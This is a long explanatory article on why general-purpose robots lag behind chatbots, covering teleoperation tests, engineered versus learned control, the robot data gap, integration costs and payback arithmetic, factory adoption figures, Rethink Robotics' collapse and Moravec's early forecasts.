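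Companies can also keep people away from the robots. A reader who appeared to speak for Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, told Brooks that a humanoid safe enough to work beside people in factories was at most 24 months away, or around the end of 2027. Brooks, who had once stood too close to a Digit when it fell, was not convinced. Holson prefers to avoid the problem by using "centaur" robots, which have arms and a head on a wheeled base.

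### Using teleoperation to find the weak part

Teleoperation can show whether a robot's hand or its AI limits what it can do. If a person can do a task by controlling the robot's hand remotely but the robot can't do it alone, the problem is in the robot's policy or the sensor data it receives.

By this test, AI was the main limit in most of Physical Intelligence's household tasks. People had controlled the same kind of gripper to record the training examples, so it could turn a key and spread peanut butter. Physical Intelligence also trained a comparison model on the same examples but skipped the earlier training on a large amount of other robot data. That model never completed a task, while the main model succeeded about half the time. Neither model had a sense of touch, so the improvement came from better AI.

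In the Toyota tests, the people who recorded the training examples succeeded in 86 percent of their attempts to take the marker out of the bag and 87 percent of their attempts to insert the plug. Comparing them with the policy is only a rough guide, because they may have had a better view than the robot or discarded some bad attempts before saving them. With touch and no wrist camera, the policy did nearly as well as they did on the bag. On the plug, the policy never succeeded more than 50 percent of the time, so the gripper was capable of much more than the policy achieved with it.

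A robot hand may not be good enough for a product even if an operator has completed a task with it. The operator may have taken ten minutes to do a one-minute job, and working faster might have overheated the motors. The fingers might also fail within a year.

When an operator fails, the result is harder to interpret. Operators usually can't feel what the robot touches, and Holson points out that they struggle to do more with a robot's fingers than open and close them. A person who could feel might succeed with the same hand. A policy might also do better than any operator, because it can react to a sensor without waiting for a person to notice and respond. Niu and colleagues suggest letting robots practice by trial and error on precise tasks that are hard to teleoperate. This doesn't require an operator who can already do the task.

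Better controls would make an operator's failure more informative. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, in which a person wears a kind of glove with a robot hand attached about 10 centimeters from their own. The robot's fingers copy the person's, sensors record what they touch, and the person feels some of the force at the joints. If skilled operators with controls like these still couldn't sort a hand of cards, the robot's hand would be a much more likely cause.

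## Engineered control, learned control and the charge that robotics fell behind

Robots' control policies have changed more than their hands in recent years, because many companies now train policies on examples instead of programming them manually. Some people in AI therefore accuse the skeptics of judging robots by outdated methods.

### One towel, four methods

Suppose a two-armed robot has to fold a towel that someone has dropped on a table. In engineered control, people write the policy as a program, using a model of the robot and of the things it touches. The model of the robot includes the length of each segment and the range of each joint. The model of the towel might be a thin sheet with four corners. The program then works in steps:

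1. Find a corner in the camera images and calculate where it is in three dimensions.
2. Calculate the joint angles that would put the gripper there.
3. Plan a path that keeps the arms from hitting the table or each other.
4. Follow the path, measuring the joints many times a second and correcting any error.
5. Close the gripper, lift the towel and look for the next corner.

Engineers can often prove that parts of such a program will work. If each correction in step 4 removes a tenth of the remaining error, and the robot makes 100 corrections a second, an error of 10 millimeters shrinks to less than 0.1 millimeters in under half a second:

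10 mm × 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.097 mm

They can also test each step separately and replace the one that fails. But the proof applies only if the model is right. As Benjie Holson points out, a wooden block can rest on one of six sides, while a towel can bunch up in countless ways. If the program mistakes a fold for a corner, the arm will move accurately to the wrong place. Still, in 2010 a robot at the University of California, Berkeley folded 50 towels out of 50 using a hand-written method for finding corners, though it took more than 20 minutes per towel.

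In imitation learning, people teleoperate the robot through the task, often hundreds of times. A neural network then learns to predict, from the camera images, what movement the person made next. Nobody tells it what a corner is. The simplest kind of training minimizes

average of (network's movement − person's movement)²

This goes wrong when people do the same task in different ways. If half of them reach for the left corner first and half for the right, the movement with the smallest average error goes to the middle of the towel. Many newer policies avoid this by starting with random numbers and refining them over several steps into one plausible movement.

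Towels suit this method. Holson notes that a robot can fold one by opening and closing its grippers, without much force or any sense of touch, and that errors of 1 to 3 centimeters don't matter. But imitation doesn't guarantee that the robot can fold a towel that looks different from those in the training data. A small mistake can leave the towel in a shape that no demonstration included, which makes the next mistake more likely. Failures can also be hard to explain. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from Toyota Research Institute, reports that one policy stayed still in 89 of 200 simulated attempts to turn a cup upside down.

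In reinforcement learning, the policy practices by trial and error, usually in a simulator. It earns points for, say, how much of the towel lies flat and folded, and training makes high-scoring movements more likely. It can discover movements that no person has demonstrated, and a computer can run thousands of simulated robots at once. However, a high score shows only that the policy works in the simulator. Ken Goldberg (2025) explains in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* that real contact depends on tiny deformations and on friction between microscopically uneven surfaces. Both are extremely hard to measure and model. A gripper that holds the edge of the towel in simulation may let it slip in reality.

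A vision-language-action model adds general knowledge to imitation. Developers start with a network that has already learned from images and text, so it can recognize a striped towel that no robot has handled. They attach a second network, which turns the first one's internal signals into movements, and train the whole system on demonstrations of many tasks. One version of the model in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) has 4.4 billion adjustable numbers in the first network and 0.6 billion in the second.

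In *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, Lin, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained 89 such policies to find out which extra data help. Images with text, written descriptions of human videos, and data from other robots all made the policies better at new tasks and at following instructions. None made a significant difference on tasks the policies had already practiced. General knowledge may therefore help a robot find the right towel without improving how it folds.

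Many working systems combine learned and engineered control. Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose machines use both to sort packages, and he has heard that Waymo's driverless taxis also combine the two. Even the Toyota policies only determine where the hands should go, and conventional software moves the joints to get them there.

### Was robotics late?

Critics charge that roboticists trusted models they had built by hand, adopted deep learning late as a result, and now mistake the limits of their old methods for limits of the problem. The last claim is about judgment, and it could be false even if the two historical claims are true.

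Deep learning has been the dominant way to label images since 2012, but it took about another decade to become dominant in research on robotic manipulation. In September 2025, Goldberg said in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* that most roboticists still believed in what he calls good old-fashioned engineering.

The charge that robotics fell behind fits walking best. Engineers had spent decades on mathematical models of balance. In 2019, researchers at ETH Zurich trained a policy in simulation that made their four-legged robot ANYmal run faster than its hand-designed controllers ever had. Ai, Dai and colleagues have since trained a single policy on about 1,000 simulated bodies, including humanoids and six-legged machines, and it worked on real robots without further training. Boston Dynamics, long famous for its hand-designed controllers, added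 reinforcement learning to its robot dog Spot in 2024 and a year later showed its humanoid Atlas handling objects with a learned policy.

OpenAI's experience points the other way. Nobody could accuse the company of distrusting deep learning. It trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a block in 2018 and to solve a Rubik's Cube in 2019. But by 2021 it had closed its robotics team, and its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba explained that progress was faster in fields with plenty of data. (OpenAI has since returned to robotics.)

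Chris Paxton, who used to favor planning and modular programs, also gives priority to data. In *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, he describes a "pretty dramatic shift" in his thinking, but he attributes the recent boom mainly to two inventions that made data easier to collect. One was ALOHA, a cheap set of arms for teleoperation. A mobile kit with four arms costs a little over $30,000, about as much as a single research arm did when Paxton was a student. The other was UMI, a handheld gripper with a camera, which lets people record training data without a robot. On this account, many roboticists adopted deep learning late partly because they had so little training data.

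### The bitter lesson and the better lesson

The charge reflects a broader argument about AI. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that exploit ever cheaper computing beat methods that build in human knowledge. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, he wrote, researchers built in what they knew, which helped at first but later held them back, until someone made a breakthrough by scaling up search or learning. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game.

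Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that learning moves the human work to designing networks and preparing data rather than removing it. For example, the best image-recognition networks of the time had a built-in rule that a cat is a cat wherever it appears in the picture. He thought learning this rule from scratch would take many times more computing. He also observed that people learn from far fewer examples, that chips were improving more slowly, and that a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a brain. One reader answered that both men were right, and that designers should build in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions but not correct ones.

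Events since 2019 have mostly favored Sutton. Within two years, researchers had shown that networks without Brooks's built-in rule could match or beat networks with it, given enough images. Slower progress in chips did not stop companies from training much larger models. But Brooks's point about examples matters more for robots than for chess. A chess program can generate unlimited data by playing against itself because the rules of the game are a perfect simulator, while no perfect simulator exists for physical objects such as towels. Goldberg accepts that Sutton's pattern will eventually hold for robots too, but asks how long that will take.

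In 2025 Brooks argued more specifically that the great successes of learning all relied on inputs prepared by engineers. Speech recognition typically cuts sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and splits them into frequency bands, using techniques that grew out of telephone engineering. Image recognition uses pixels arranged in a grid, and its classic networks imitate the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Language models use text split into pieces from a set of roughly 50,000 common ones, and each piece becomes a long list of numbers. People had long known how to store and transmit sound, pictures and writing, but not touch, so Brooks concluded that nobody yet knew how to prepare touch data for learning.

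The history is sound, but the preparation may have been convenient rather than necessary. Some speech systems now learn from the raw sound wave. Brooks explains that software chooses how to split text into pieces largely from statistics, and that the lists of numbers representing those pieces are learned. However, touch readings helped Niu and colleagues' robot hands only in a model designed to use them. Brooks would expect this, although designing that model took one research project rather than decades.

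Roboticists were still divided in May 2025, when six of them debated in Atlanta whether data would "solve" robotics. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published the arguments in *Data will solve robotics and automation*. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Daniela Rus said that models based on physics cannot capture tasks such as folding laundry. Russ Tedrake described robots that cored and sliced apples and recovered from mistakes, though no one had programmed them to recover. Leslie Kaelbling replied that systems built without models may work and then suddenly fail.

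To some extent they were talking about different goals. Rus and Tedrake wanted robots that can handle new situations, while Kaelbling wanted to understand a system well enough to trust it when safety is at stake. Learned policies have so far made much more progress on handling new situations.

### A hundred thousand years of data

Goldberg's best-known argument is that robots lack about 100,000 years of data. The figure is roughly how long a person would take to read or view everything used to train a large vision-language model, and Goldberg credits it to Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. A rough check for text alone gives a similar answer. Suppose a model learns from 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, and a person reads 250 words a minute without ever stopping. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is 20,000 tokens an hour:

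15 trillion ÷ 20,000 = 750 million hours ≈ 86,000 years

In August 2025, the largest teleoperated dataset Goldberg knew of contained about one year of data, and its makers had needed almost that long to collect it. At that rate, he wrote, a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years. That was a way to show the size of the gap, since companies can use more robots:

100,000 years ÷ 10,000 robots = 10 years

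These robots would have to run day and night. If each had an operator for only eight hours a day, they would need 30 years. Either way, the operators would work about 877 million hours. At $20 an hour, that would cost $17.5 billion, which the largest technology companies could afford.

The estimate also assumes that an hour of reading is worth an hour of robot movement. The Toyota policies produce 20 numbers ten times a second, or 720,000 an hour, which is 36 times the number of tokens a person reads in an hour. Comparing those numbers with tokens, instead of comparing hours, would shrink the gap to under 3,000 years. But movements a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so most of the numbers add little information. It is also uncertain whether robots need as much data as language models. They might need less, because vision-language-action models start with knowledge from the web,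 but Goldberg suspects they need more because he thinks movement is more complex than language.

Robots can also learn from data that is cheaper to collect than teleoperation data. Simulation already supplies most of the practice for walking, though much less for handling objects. Goldberg was also doubtful about human video, because it is hard to work out exact three-dimensional finger movements from a flat picture. Later results have been more encouraging. In *EgoScale* (2026), robots kept improving as the human video used in training increased from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. *UniWAM* (2026) found that human video made performance worse in small datasets but helped once the training data reached 1,000 hours.

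Data from one robot can help another too. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), from the robot maker AgiBot, tested two robots on 100 tasks. One supplied less than 2 percent of the training data, but its success rate rose from 13.4 to 31.1 percent as the total grew from 300 to 30,000 hours.

The largest new datasets come from devices that record a person's hand movements directly, which avoids the problem Goldberg raised with video. Xiaomi collected over 100,000 hours with handheld grippers, and Generalist collected over 500,000 hours with wearable devices.

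| Data | Hours | Years, if recorded nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota Research Institute's demonstrations, 2025 | 1,700 | 0.2 |
| *GE-Act 2.0*, 2026 | 30,000 | 3.4 |
| Xiaomi's handheld grippers, 2026 | 100,000 | 11 |
| Ambi's package-sorting robots, over four years | 193,000 | 22 |
| Generalist's wearable devices, 2026 | 500,000 | 57 |
| All videos on YouTube, by Goldberg's estimate | 307 million | 35,000 |
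| Goldberg's target | 877 million | 100,000 |

In November 2025, when it had 270,000 hours of data, Generalist announced in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* that robotics was "no longer limited by data." By Goldberg's measure, it still needed more than 3,000 times as much. The collection nearly doubled in the next five months, and at that pace it would reach his target in about 2031. But growth that fast rarely lasts that long, and the later hours would help only if they covered something new. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) found that policies coped better with new places and objects when they had trained in more places and on more objects. Extra demonstrations in the same places did not help as clearly.

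### What more data buys

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* reports the most careful test of training on many tasks. A large behavior model is a policy trained on demonstrations of many tasks, here about 1,700 hours covering more than 500 tasks. The team trained these models further on a new task and compared them with policies trained only on that task. They ran 1,800 real-world trials in random order, and the people running the robot did not know which policy they were testing.

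The broadly trained models did better overall, especially when the surroundings changed. In simulation, they needed less than 30 percent as many demonstrations of a new task to do equally well. On one real task, setting a breakfast table, a broadly trained model that used 15 percent of the demonstrations beat a specialist that used all of them but never completed the task. Even the broadly trained models still had low success rates on the hardest tasks.

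Larger datasets have brought further gains, though each gain has required more data than the last. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* tested four household tasks in rooms new to the robot. The robot succeeded 26 percent of the time without training on handheld-gripper data, 53 percent with 2,500 hours and 75 percent with 20,000 hours. The final doubling of the data added only 6 percentage points.

In *GE-Act 2.0*, the success rate of the robot with most of the training data rose from 17.1 to 44.1 percent as the data grew a hundredfold, or about 13.5 points for each tenfold increase. If that trend continued, 99 percent success would take about 350 million hours, or 40,000 years, of data. That is surprisingly close to Goldberg's figure, but two data points are a weak basis for extrapolating that far. The test was also very demanding, because the robots attempted all 100 tasks in new scenes without extra training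 for any of them.

A company that wants robots to do only a few tasks can manage with far less data. Generalist reports that its GEN-1 model, announced in April 2026, reached 99 percent success on several tasks after about one hour of robot data for each. It folded 86 T-shirts in a row and packed blocks 1,800 times in a row. By the 3/n rule, these streaks put the failure rate below about 3.5 percent for shirts and 0.2 percent for blocks, if the company did not select its best runs. Generalist acknowledges that some other tasks fell short of 99 percent.

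More data helps less when a task demands precision. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained a simulated arm to put a peg in a hole and varied the clearance between the two. For a 50 percent success rate, their results fit this formula, where P is the clearance in millimeters:

log₂(demonstrations needed) = 8.59 / (P − 2.35) + 7.62

This gives about 430 demonstrations for a clearance of 10 millimeters, 1,900 for 5 and 7,300 for 4. At 3 millimeters, tighter than any clearance tested, it gives 1.9 million, and at 2.35 millimeters no amount of data would be enough.

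That limit depends on the system and how it is trained. Without a wrist camera, it rose to 3.85 millimeters. It fell to 1.27 millimeters when the policy learned from a program that pushed the peg straight in, instead of a more careful one that paused to realign it. The direct program failed about half the time at a clearance of 5 millimeters, compared with 2 percent for the careful one, but its successes were easier to imitate. Engineered control can reach high precision without demonstrations if its model of the parts is accurate.

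### Method, data or physics

Control methods caused most of the delay in robot walking. Capable legged robots already existed, simulators could provide the training, and learned policies soon outperformed hand-designed ones on the same machines.

For manipulation, lack of data was probably the bigger obstacle. OpenAI had excellent methods in 2019 but still gave up on robotics for lack of data. Generalist later compared three versions of its system on three tasks. A network trained only on the task succeeded 19 percent of the time on average, and the same kind of network reached 64 percent after training on the company's large dataset. GEN-1 reached 99 percent with more data and better methods. The first improvement came from data alone, but the company does not say how much of the second came from data.

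Yet the field caused part of the shortage itself. The technology for a handheld gripper with a camera already existed in 2015, and roboticists might have built one sooner if more of them had expected learning to work. Changing methods earlier could have saved several years, though probably not the whole decade.

Physics contributed to the lag in robotics by making data hard to collect. Contact is hard to simulate, so robots have to learn much of it from recordings people make in real time. Precise work also depends on good sensors, which more data cannot replace.

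The charge is therefore fair to some skeptics and unfair to others. A roboticist who said in 2015 that robots would not fold laundry because nobody could model cloth mistook a limit of one method for a limit on what robots could do. One who doubts today that a robot will fold whatever it finds in a stranger's laundry basket, thousands of times without help, is not making that mistake, because learned policies also have difficulty with this task. The best evidence on how they improve with data suggests that they will need much more data to do it.

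## What it costs to put a robot to work

Even a robot that works dependably may not be worth buying, because its price is only part of what the customer pays. Integration cost is everything a customer spends to make a robot work at a site beyond the price of the robot. Suppose a metalworking firm buys an arm to load blocks of metal into a milling machine and take out the finished parts. The arm arrives without a gripper, and the firm still has to pay for most of the following:

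| Item | What it covers in this example |
|---|---|
| Tooling and fixtures | A gripper that fits the part, and trays that hold every block in a known position |
| Guarding | A fence, or sensors that stop the arm when someone comes close |
| Programming | The arm's movements, and what it should do if a block is missing |
| Safety approval | An assessment of the whole setup, including the sharp parts the arm carries |
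| Links to machines and software | Signals that tell the arm when the mill has finished and its door is open |
| Training | Teaching staff to restart and adjust the arm |
| Maintenance | Spare parts and service visits |
| Downtime | Production lost during installation and after breakdowns |

*The State of Industrial Robotics* (Sanneman, Fourie and Shah, 2020) draws on interviews with managers and engineers at nine European robot makers, research institutes and manufacturers. One factory used robot arms sold as safe around people, but kept them behind Plexiglas because the parts they handled had sharp edges. A robot maker counted 17 to 20 communication protocols in use across the industry. Companies pay many of these costs again when the product changes. Two manufacturers said companies often scrap their robots when a production line closes, because that is cheaper than adapting them to a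 new line.

Several people in the industry have estimated how integration cost compares with the price of the robot. Robotics Business Review's *Beyond ROI* reports a rule from the Boston Consulting Group. In *Manufacturing in America*, Berger, Sanneman and colleagues (2020) report another, which they heard from American manufacturers they visited. Inbolt's *What are Integration Costs?* quotes Zane Michael of the robot maker Yaskawa Motoman as saying that the complete package, robot included, costs four to six times as much as the arm. *Time and Money* cites him for the claim that integration alone costs that much.

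| Source | Estimate | Integration cost per dollar of robot |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Consulting Group | The project costs at least three times as much as the robot, or four to five times with conveyors or other machinery | $2, or $3 to $4 |
| Berger and colleagues | The robot is about a quarter of the total | $3 |
| Michael | The project costs four to six times as much as the robot | $3 to $5 |
| A robot maker, to Sanneman and colleagues | Integration costs four to five times as much as the robot | $4 to $5 |

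These are rules of thumb rather than averages from real projects, but they all make integration the larger part of the bill.

### A payback sum for one robot

The payback time is how long a robot takes to save as much money as the customer spent on it. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values a year's installations of factory robots at $16.7 billion, or about $31,000 per robot. So assume that the arm at the milling machine costs $30,000 and that integration costs three times as much, for a total of $120,000. The other numbers are invented:

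- The arm works two shifts, or 4,000 hours a year.
- A worker costs $30 an hour, including benefits.
- The arm handles 80 percent as many parts per hour as a person.
- It needs help four times an hour, and each call takes three minutes of a worker's time, which adds up to 0.2 hours of help per hour.
- Maintenance costs $4,000 a year. That is about 13 percent of the arm's price, within the 10 to 15 percent that Standard Bots' *How much do robots cost* gives for service contracts.

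yearly saving = hours × wage × (speed − help) − maintenance

4,000 × $30 × (0.8 − 0.2) − $4,000 = $68,000

payback time = $120,000 / $68,000 ≈ 1.8 years

The table makes one number at a time twice as bad or twice as good and leaves the others alone.

| Number changed | Twice as bad | Payback | Twice as good | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the arm | $60,000 | 2.2 years | $15,000 | 1.5 years |
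| Calls for help per hour | 8 | 2.7 years | 2 | 1.5 years |
| Integration cost | $180,000 | 3.1 years | $45,000 | 1.1 years |
| Hours per year | 2,000 | 3.8 years | 8,000 | 0.9 years |
| Speed compared with a person | 40% | 6.0 years | 160% | 0.7 years |

Payback time here depends most on the arm's speed and least on its price. Speed matters so much partly because a worker has to help this arm a lot. At half its speed, it would do 0.4 hours of human work per hour but still take 0.2 hours of a worker's time. Even a free arm would take 1.3 years to pay back its integration cost. Halving the wage delays payback as much as halving the hours, so the same robot pays off later where labor is cheap.

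The number of hours a robot works depends on demand, which the buyer has to forecast. In November 2025 the American supermarket chain Kroger announced that it would close three of its eight robotic warehouses. Tom Andersson, an analyst of warehouse automation, told the Financial Times in *Don't hold your breath for robots' ChatGPT moment* that such a warehouse needs a minimum volume of orders to make money. Planning one can take three years, by which time the forecast may be wrong.

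A cheap humanoid would save money mainly by reducing integration. It could stand where the worker stood, take blocks from the same bin, press the mill's buttons and read its screen. Suppose it costs $20,000 to buy and only $10,000 to integrate, and matches the arm in hours and maintenance.

| Speed compared with a person | Calls for help per hour | Payback |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 11 months |
| 25% | 4 | 15 years |
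| 25% | 1 | 18 months |

The humanoid would be a better investment than the arm if it worked at half a person's speed. At a quarter of a person's speed, the pace of Figure's package sorter, it would be nearly worthless unless it rarely needed help, and the factory would need four of them to match one person. A low price also would not make a heavy walking robot safe to stand beside or keep it running for a whole shift. The Financial Times notes that Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot runs for about 90 minutes on a charge, while warehouse staff commonly work ten-hour shifts.

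### How many robots factories use

Factories are buying many ordinary robots despite these costs. They installed over 600,000 in 2025, 11 percent more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Robot density is the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. The densities below come from the International Federation of Robotics (2026) and Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026).

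| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Robot density |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 193 |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% | 323 |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% | 452 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 1,066 |
| Germany | Just under 25,000 | −8% | 469 |
| World | Over 600,000 | +11% | 152 |

China installs more robots than the rest of the world combined but ranks only 19th in density, because it has so many factory workers. Singapore ranks second, with 873. These densities can't be compared with older ones. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global robot density in factories doubled in seven years* (2024) gave a world average of 162 for 2023 and ranked China third, so the federation has probably changed its method or its employment figures since.

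Robots are concentrated in a few industries. According to figures in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), makers of electronics, cars, and metal goods and machinery installed 72 percent of China's new robots in 2025. Car and electronics factories often make the same product for years, which gives a robot time to pay for itself.

### Why small firms buy so few

Between 2018 and early 2020, Berger and colleagues visited 34 American manufacturers with fewer than 500 workers and asked what technology they had bought in the past five years. The researchers had read forecasts of a wave of robots and were surprised to find very few. One Ohio car-parts supplier had 105 robots, but Japanese suppliers had bought the company and brought it into their supply networks. The other small Ohio firms had bought one robot in total.

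Virtually all the owners had bought new machines, such as computer-controlled milling machines. But small manufacturers typically make many different parts in small batches, and a robot needs one large, repeated order. An owner who sold parts to Tesla would have bought a robot four years earlier if he had known how much Tesla would order, but Tesla made no long-term commitment. A firm in Arizona took almost seven years to find the one operation its robot could do well. Another firm made about 16,000 versions of its force sensors and used robots for those it sold in large numbers, while people assembled others by hand.

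Whether it is worth switching the arm at the milling machine to a new part depends on the batch size. The arm saves $17 for every hour it runs. If the new part requires different gripper fingers, another tray and a new program, at a total cost of $5,000, the arm has to work on that part for 294 hours, or nearly four weeks of double shifts, to recover the cost. For a batch that takes a week, the firm would do better to give a worker the new drawing.

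Approval can also take years. One firm bought a robot to weld parts for the US Navy, then waited four years for the Navy to certify the welds. Small firms rarely have staff who can adapt a robot, so they depend on integrators, companies that design and install robot systems. Some owners distrust integrators, and one chief executive claimed that they win business by telling a customer's competitors how they solved its problems.

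These visits took place before the recent progress in learned control, and there are signs that robots are spreading. *Disparities in robot adoption among U.S. manufacturers*, a survey of 428 establishments, found that robots had begun to reach small and medium-sized firms after being used mainly in large car plants. But most manufacturers still have none. Ben Armstrong of MIT put the share of American manufacturers with robots at slightly under 10 percent in 2022, according to MIT Sloan. The Body Problem's *The Robots Nobody Bought* cites a business survey in which 8.3 percent of manufacturers used robots, while 31 percent used software and 30 percent used specialized equipment.

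### Baxter, the robot that was supposed to be easy to install

Rodney Brooks and Ann Whittaker founded Rethink Robotics in 2008 to sell robots to such firms. Its two-armed Baxter, introduced in 2012, was supposed to be cheap, work next to people without a fence, and learn new tasks from ordinary workers without a programmer. Sawyer, a later one-armed model, sold for around $26,000 with accessories, while arms from the Danish company Universal Robots started at close to $50,000, according to ASME's *Rise and Fall of Rethink Robotics*.

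Both Rethink models had a spring in each joint, between the gearbox and the arm. The spring softened collisions, and the robot used its stretch to measure how hard the arm was pushing. This allowed Rethink to use lighter motors and cheaper gearboxes, but it made the arms slower and less precise. Rapid-Line, a metal fabricator in Michigan, bought two Baxters to load and unload computer-controlled machines, a job much like that of the arm in the payback calculation. The robots kept missing their target positions, and the staff spent a lot of time troubleshooting. When orders for the part they handled fell, Rapid-Line sold the robots.

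Rethink had sold about 1,000 robots by September 2015, a good portion of them to universities, according to *Inside the Rethink Robotics shutdown* (Crowe, 2018). Universal Robots had sold more than 8,000 by the end of that year. One distributor sold no Rethink robots in its first 12 months, then switched to Universal and sold 18 in a year. Rethink had raised $149.5 million but ran short of cash. A Chinese company was going to buy it but backed out, fearing that the US government would object, and Rethink closed in October 2018. Worldwide robot sales had grown 31 percent in 2017, according to MIT Technology Review's *Demise of Rethink Robotics*, so weak demand for robots in general was not the reason Rethink closed.

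Paul Maeder, who invested in Rethink and sat on its board, told ASME that customers cared little about how quickly they could retrain a robot, because they rarely moved their production lines. The firms most likely to buy a robot had long production runs and wanted speed and precision. For the small firms that could not use robots because their products kept changing, easy programming removed only one cost. Cox Container, a plastics firm in Alabama, still had to pay a machine shop to build a gripper for its Sawyer robot. A car manufacturer told Sanneman and colleagues that some easy-to-program arms had not yet made integration faster because they weren't robust enough for its factories.

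Universal Robots sold only the arm and left the grippers and cameras to other suppliers. Its customers paid more for the arm and still had to integrate it, but it was fast and accurate enough to be useful. The payback calculation also favors the faster arm, because halving an arm's speed loses far more money than halving its price saves. Most of these explanations come from distributors and an investor speaking in hindsight, but Brooks acknowledged the risk in a 2012 talk, where he admitted that Baxter was a poor choice for precise work and said he did not know whether customers would value its flexibility.

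### Brooks's four time scales

Rethink had raised $62 million and attracted national press coverage before it sold any robots. Brooks says people confuse the speeds of four processes, including hype and deployment. In his essay of August 1, 2026, he gives each process its own time scale.

| Process | How long it takes, according to Brooks | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 10 to 20 years from an idea to solid lab demonstrations, sometimes much longer | The first mathematical model of a neuron appeared in 1943, and neural networks took over image labeling in 2012 |
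| Hype | Months | Ads for AI agents covered San Francisco's buses within about a year |
| Deployment at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Linux began in 1991, and Microsoft adopted it in 2012 |
| Reshaping the economy | Over 50 years of use at scale | Home electrification, container shipping |

Brooks writes that people can overestimate how quickly customers will adopt a technology because, once it works in the lab, improvements arrive every six months or so. In *Deployment at scale takes decades* (April 2025), he gave an example from his own research, a 1985 paper on how a robot could correct its map when it returned to a place it had seen before. The method took about 30 years to start becoming practical.

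Factories also keep their machines for a long time. The car manufacturer that Sanneman and colleagues interviewed expects a robot to run day and night for at least seven years. One American firm that Berger's team visited still used milling machines from the 1940s next to new ones, and its owner was looking for more of the old kind. Even a better, cheap robot would not replace equipment like this quickly.

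Robots can be deployed faster than Brooks's histories suggest. China's robot density rose 147 percent in the five years to 2025. The International Federation of Robotics credits a national strategy that began ten years ago, and Chinese suppliers now make more than half of the robots that the country installs. But the industrial robot was already a mature product, which American firms were buying in the 1980s. China's experience is therefore good evidence that a country can adopt a proven machine quickly, but little evidence of how soon a new kind of robot will be ready. Worldwide, the federation expects gradual growth. It forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029, which implies an increase of less than 8 percent a year.

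ChatGPT is a harder case for Brooks. It reached 100 million monthly users within two months, according to the Financial Times. He could reply, correctly, that trying a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a business around one. But this suggests that the speed of adoption depends on how much the customer has to change, and ChatGPT needed almost no integration.

Optimists about general-purpose robots can use the same reasoning. If robots spread slowly because of integration, a robot that needs little of it could spread much faster than earlier ones. Generalist's model needed only about an hour of robot data for each of its best tasks. If training like that cut the cost of switching the milling arm to a new part from $5,000 to $500, the arm would recover the $500 in about 29 hours, and a one-week batch would be worth automating. The International Federation of Robotics says that easier programming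 and integration are already reducing costs, though it represents the industry that sells the robots.

New AI models have not yet solved the cost problem. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose robot models, still lists high system cost and the lack of common integration standards as obstacles. Better AI mostly saves on programming and on fixtures that hold parts in exact positions. It might make safety approval harder, because engineers cannot check every movement of a learned policy in advance the way they can with a fixed program.

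Brooks dismisses the idea that adoption is speeding up without considering any of this or comparing older technologies with newer ones. His histories are a good reason to distrust anyone who promises an economic transformation within two years of a lab demonstration, but they don't show that it must take 50 years. If general-purpose robots do spread faster than earlier technologies, integration costs should fall noticeably from one customer's site to the next, long before the robots show up in economic statistics.

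## Early forecasts of humanlike robots

Some roboticists have also been among the most optimistic forecasters. Hans Moravec, for example, expected in 1998 that humanlike machines would arrive within about forty years. He wrote that many long-time AI researchers found a few centuries more believable.

Moravec's optimism came from working with slow computers. As a student at Stanford University in the 1970s, he used a wheeled robot with a camera. According to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), the robot stood still for 10 to 15 minutes to process each image, rolled forward a meter and stopped again. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and lacked only the right programs. Moravec decided that they were far too slow, and that robots would get better as computing got cheaper.

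### From the retina to a date

Moravec needed to know how much computing a brain does. He started with the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it well and robot vision programs did similar work. The retina detects edges and motion in about a million small patches of the image, ten times a second. An efficient program needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

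1 million × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second)

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied by that:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about 1/30 of his estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about 1/30 of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody had measured that share, and 1/10 or 1/100 might have seemed just as plausible.

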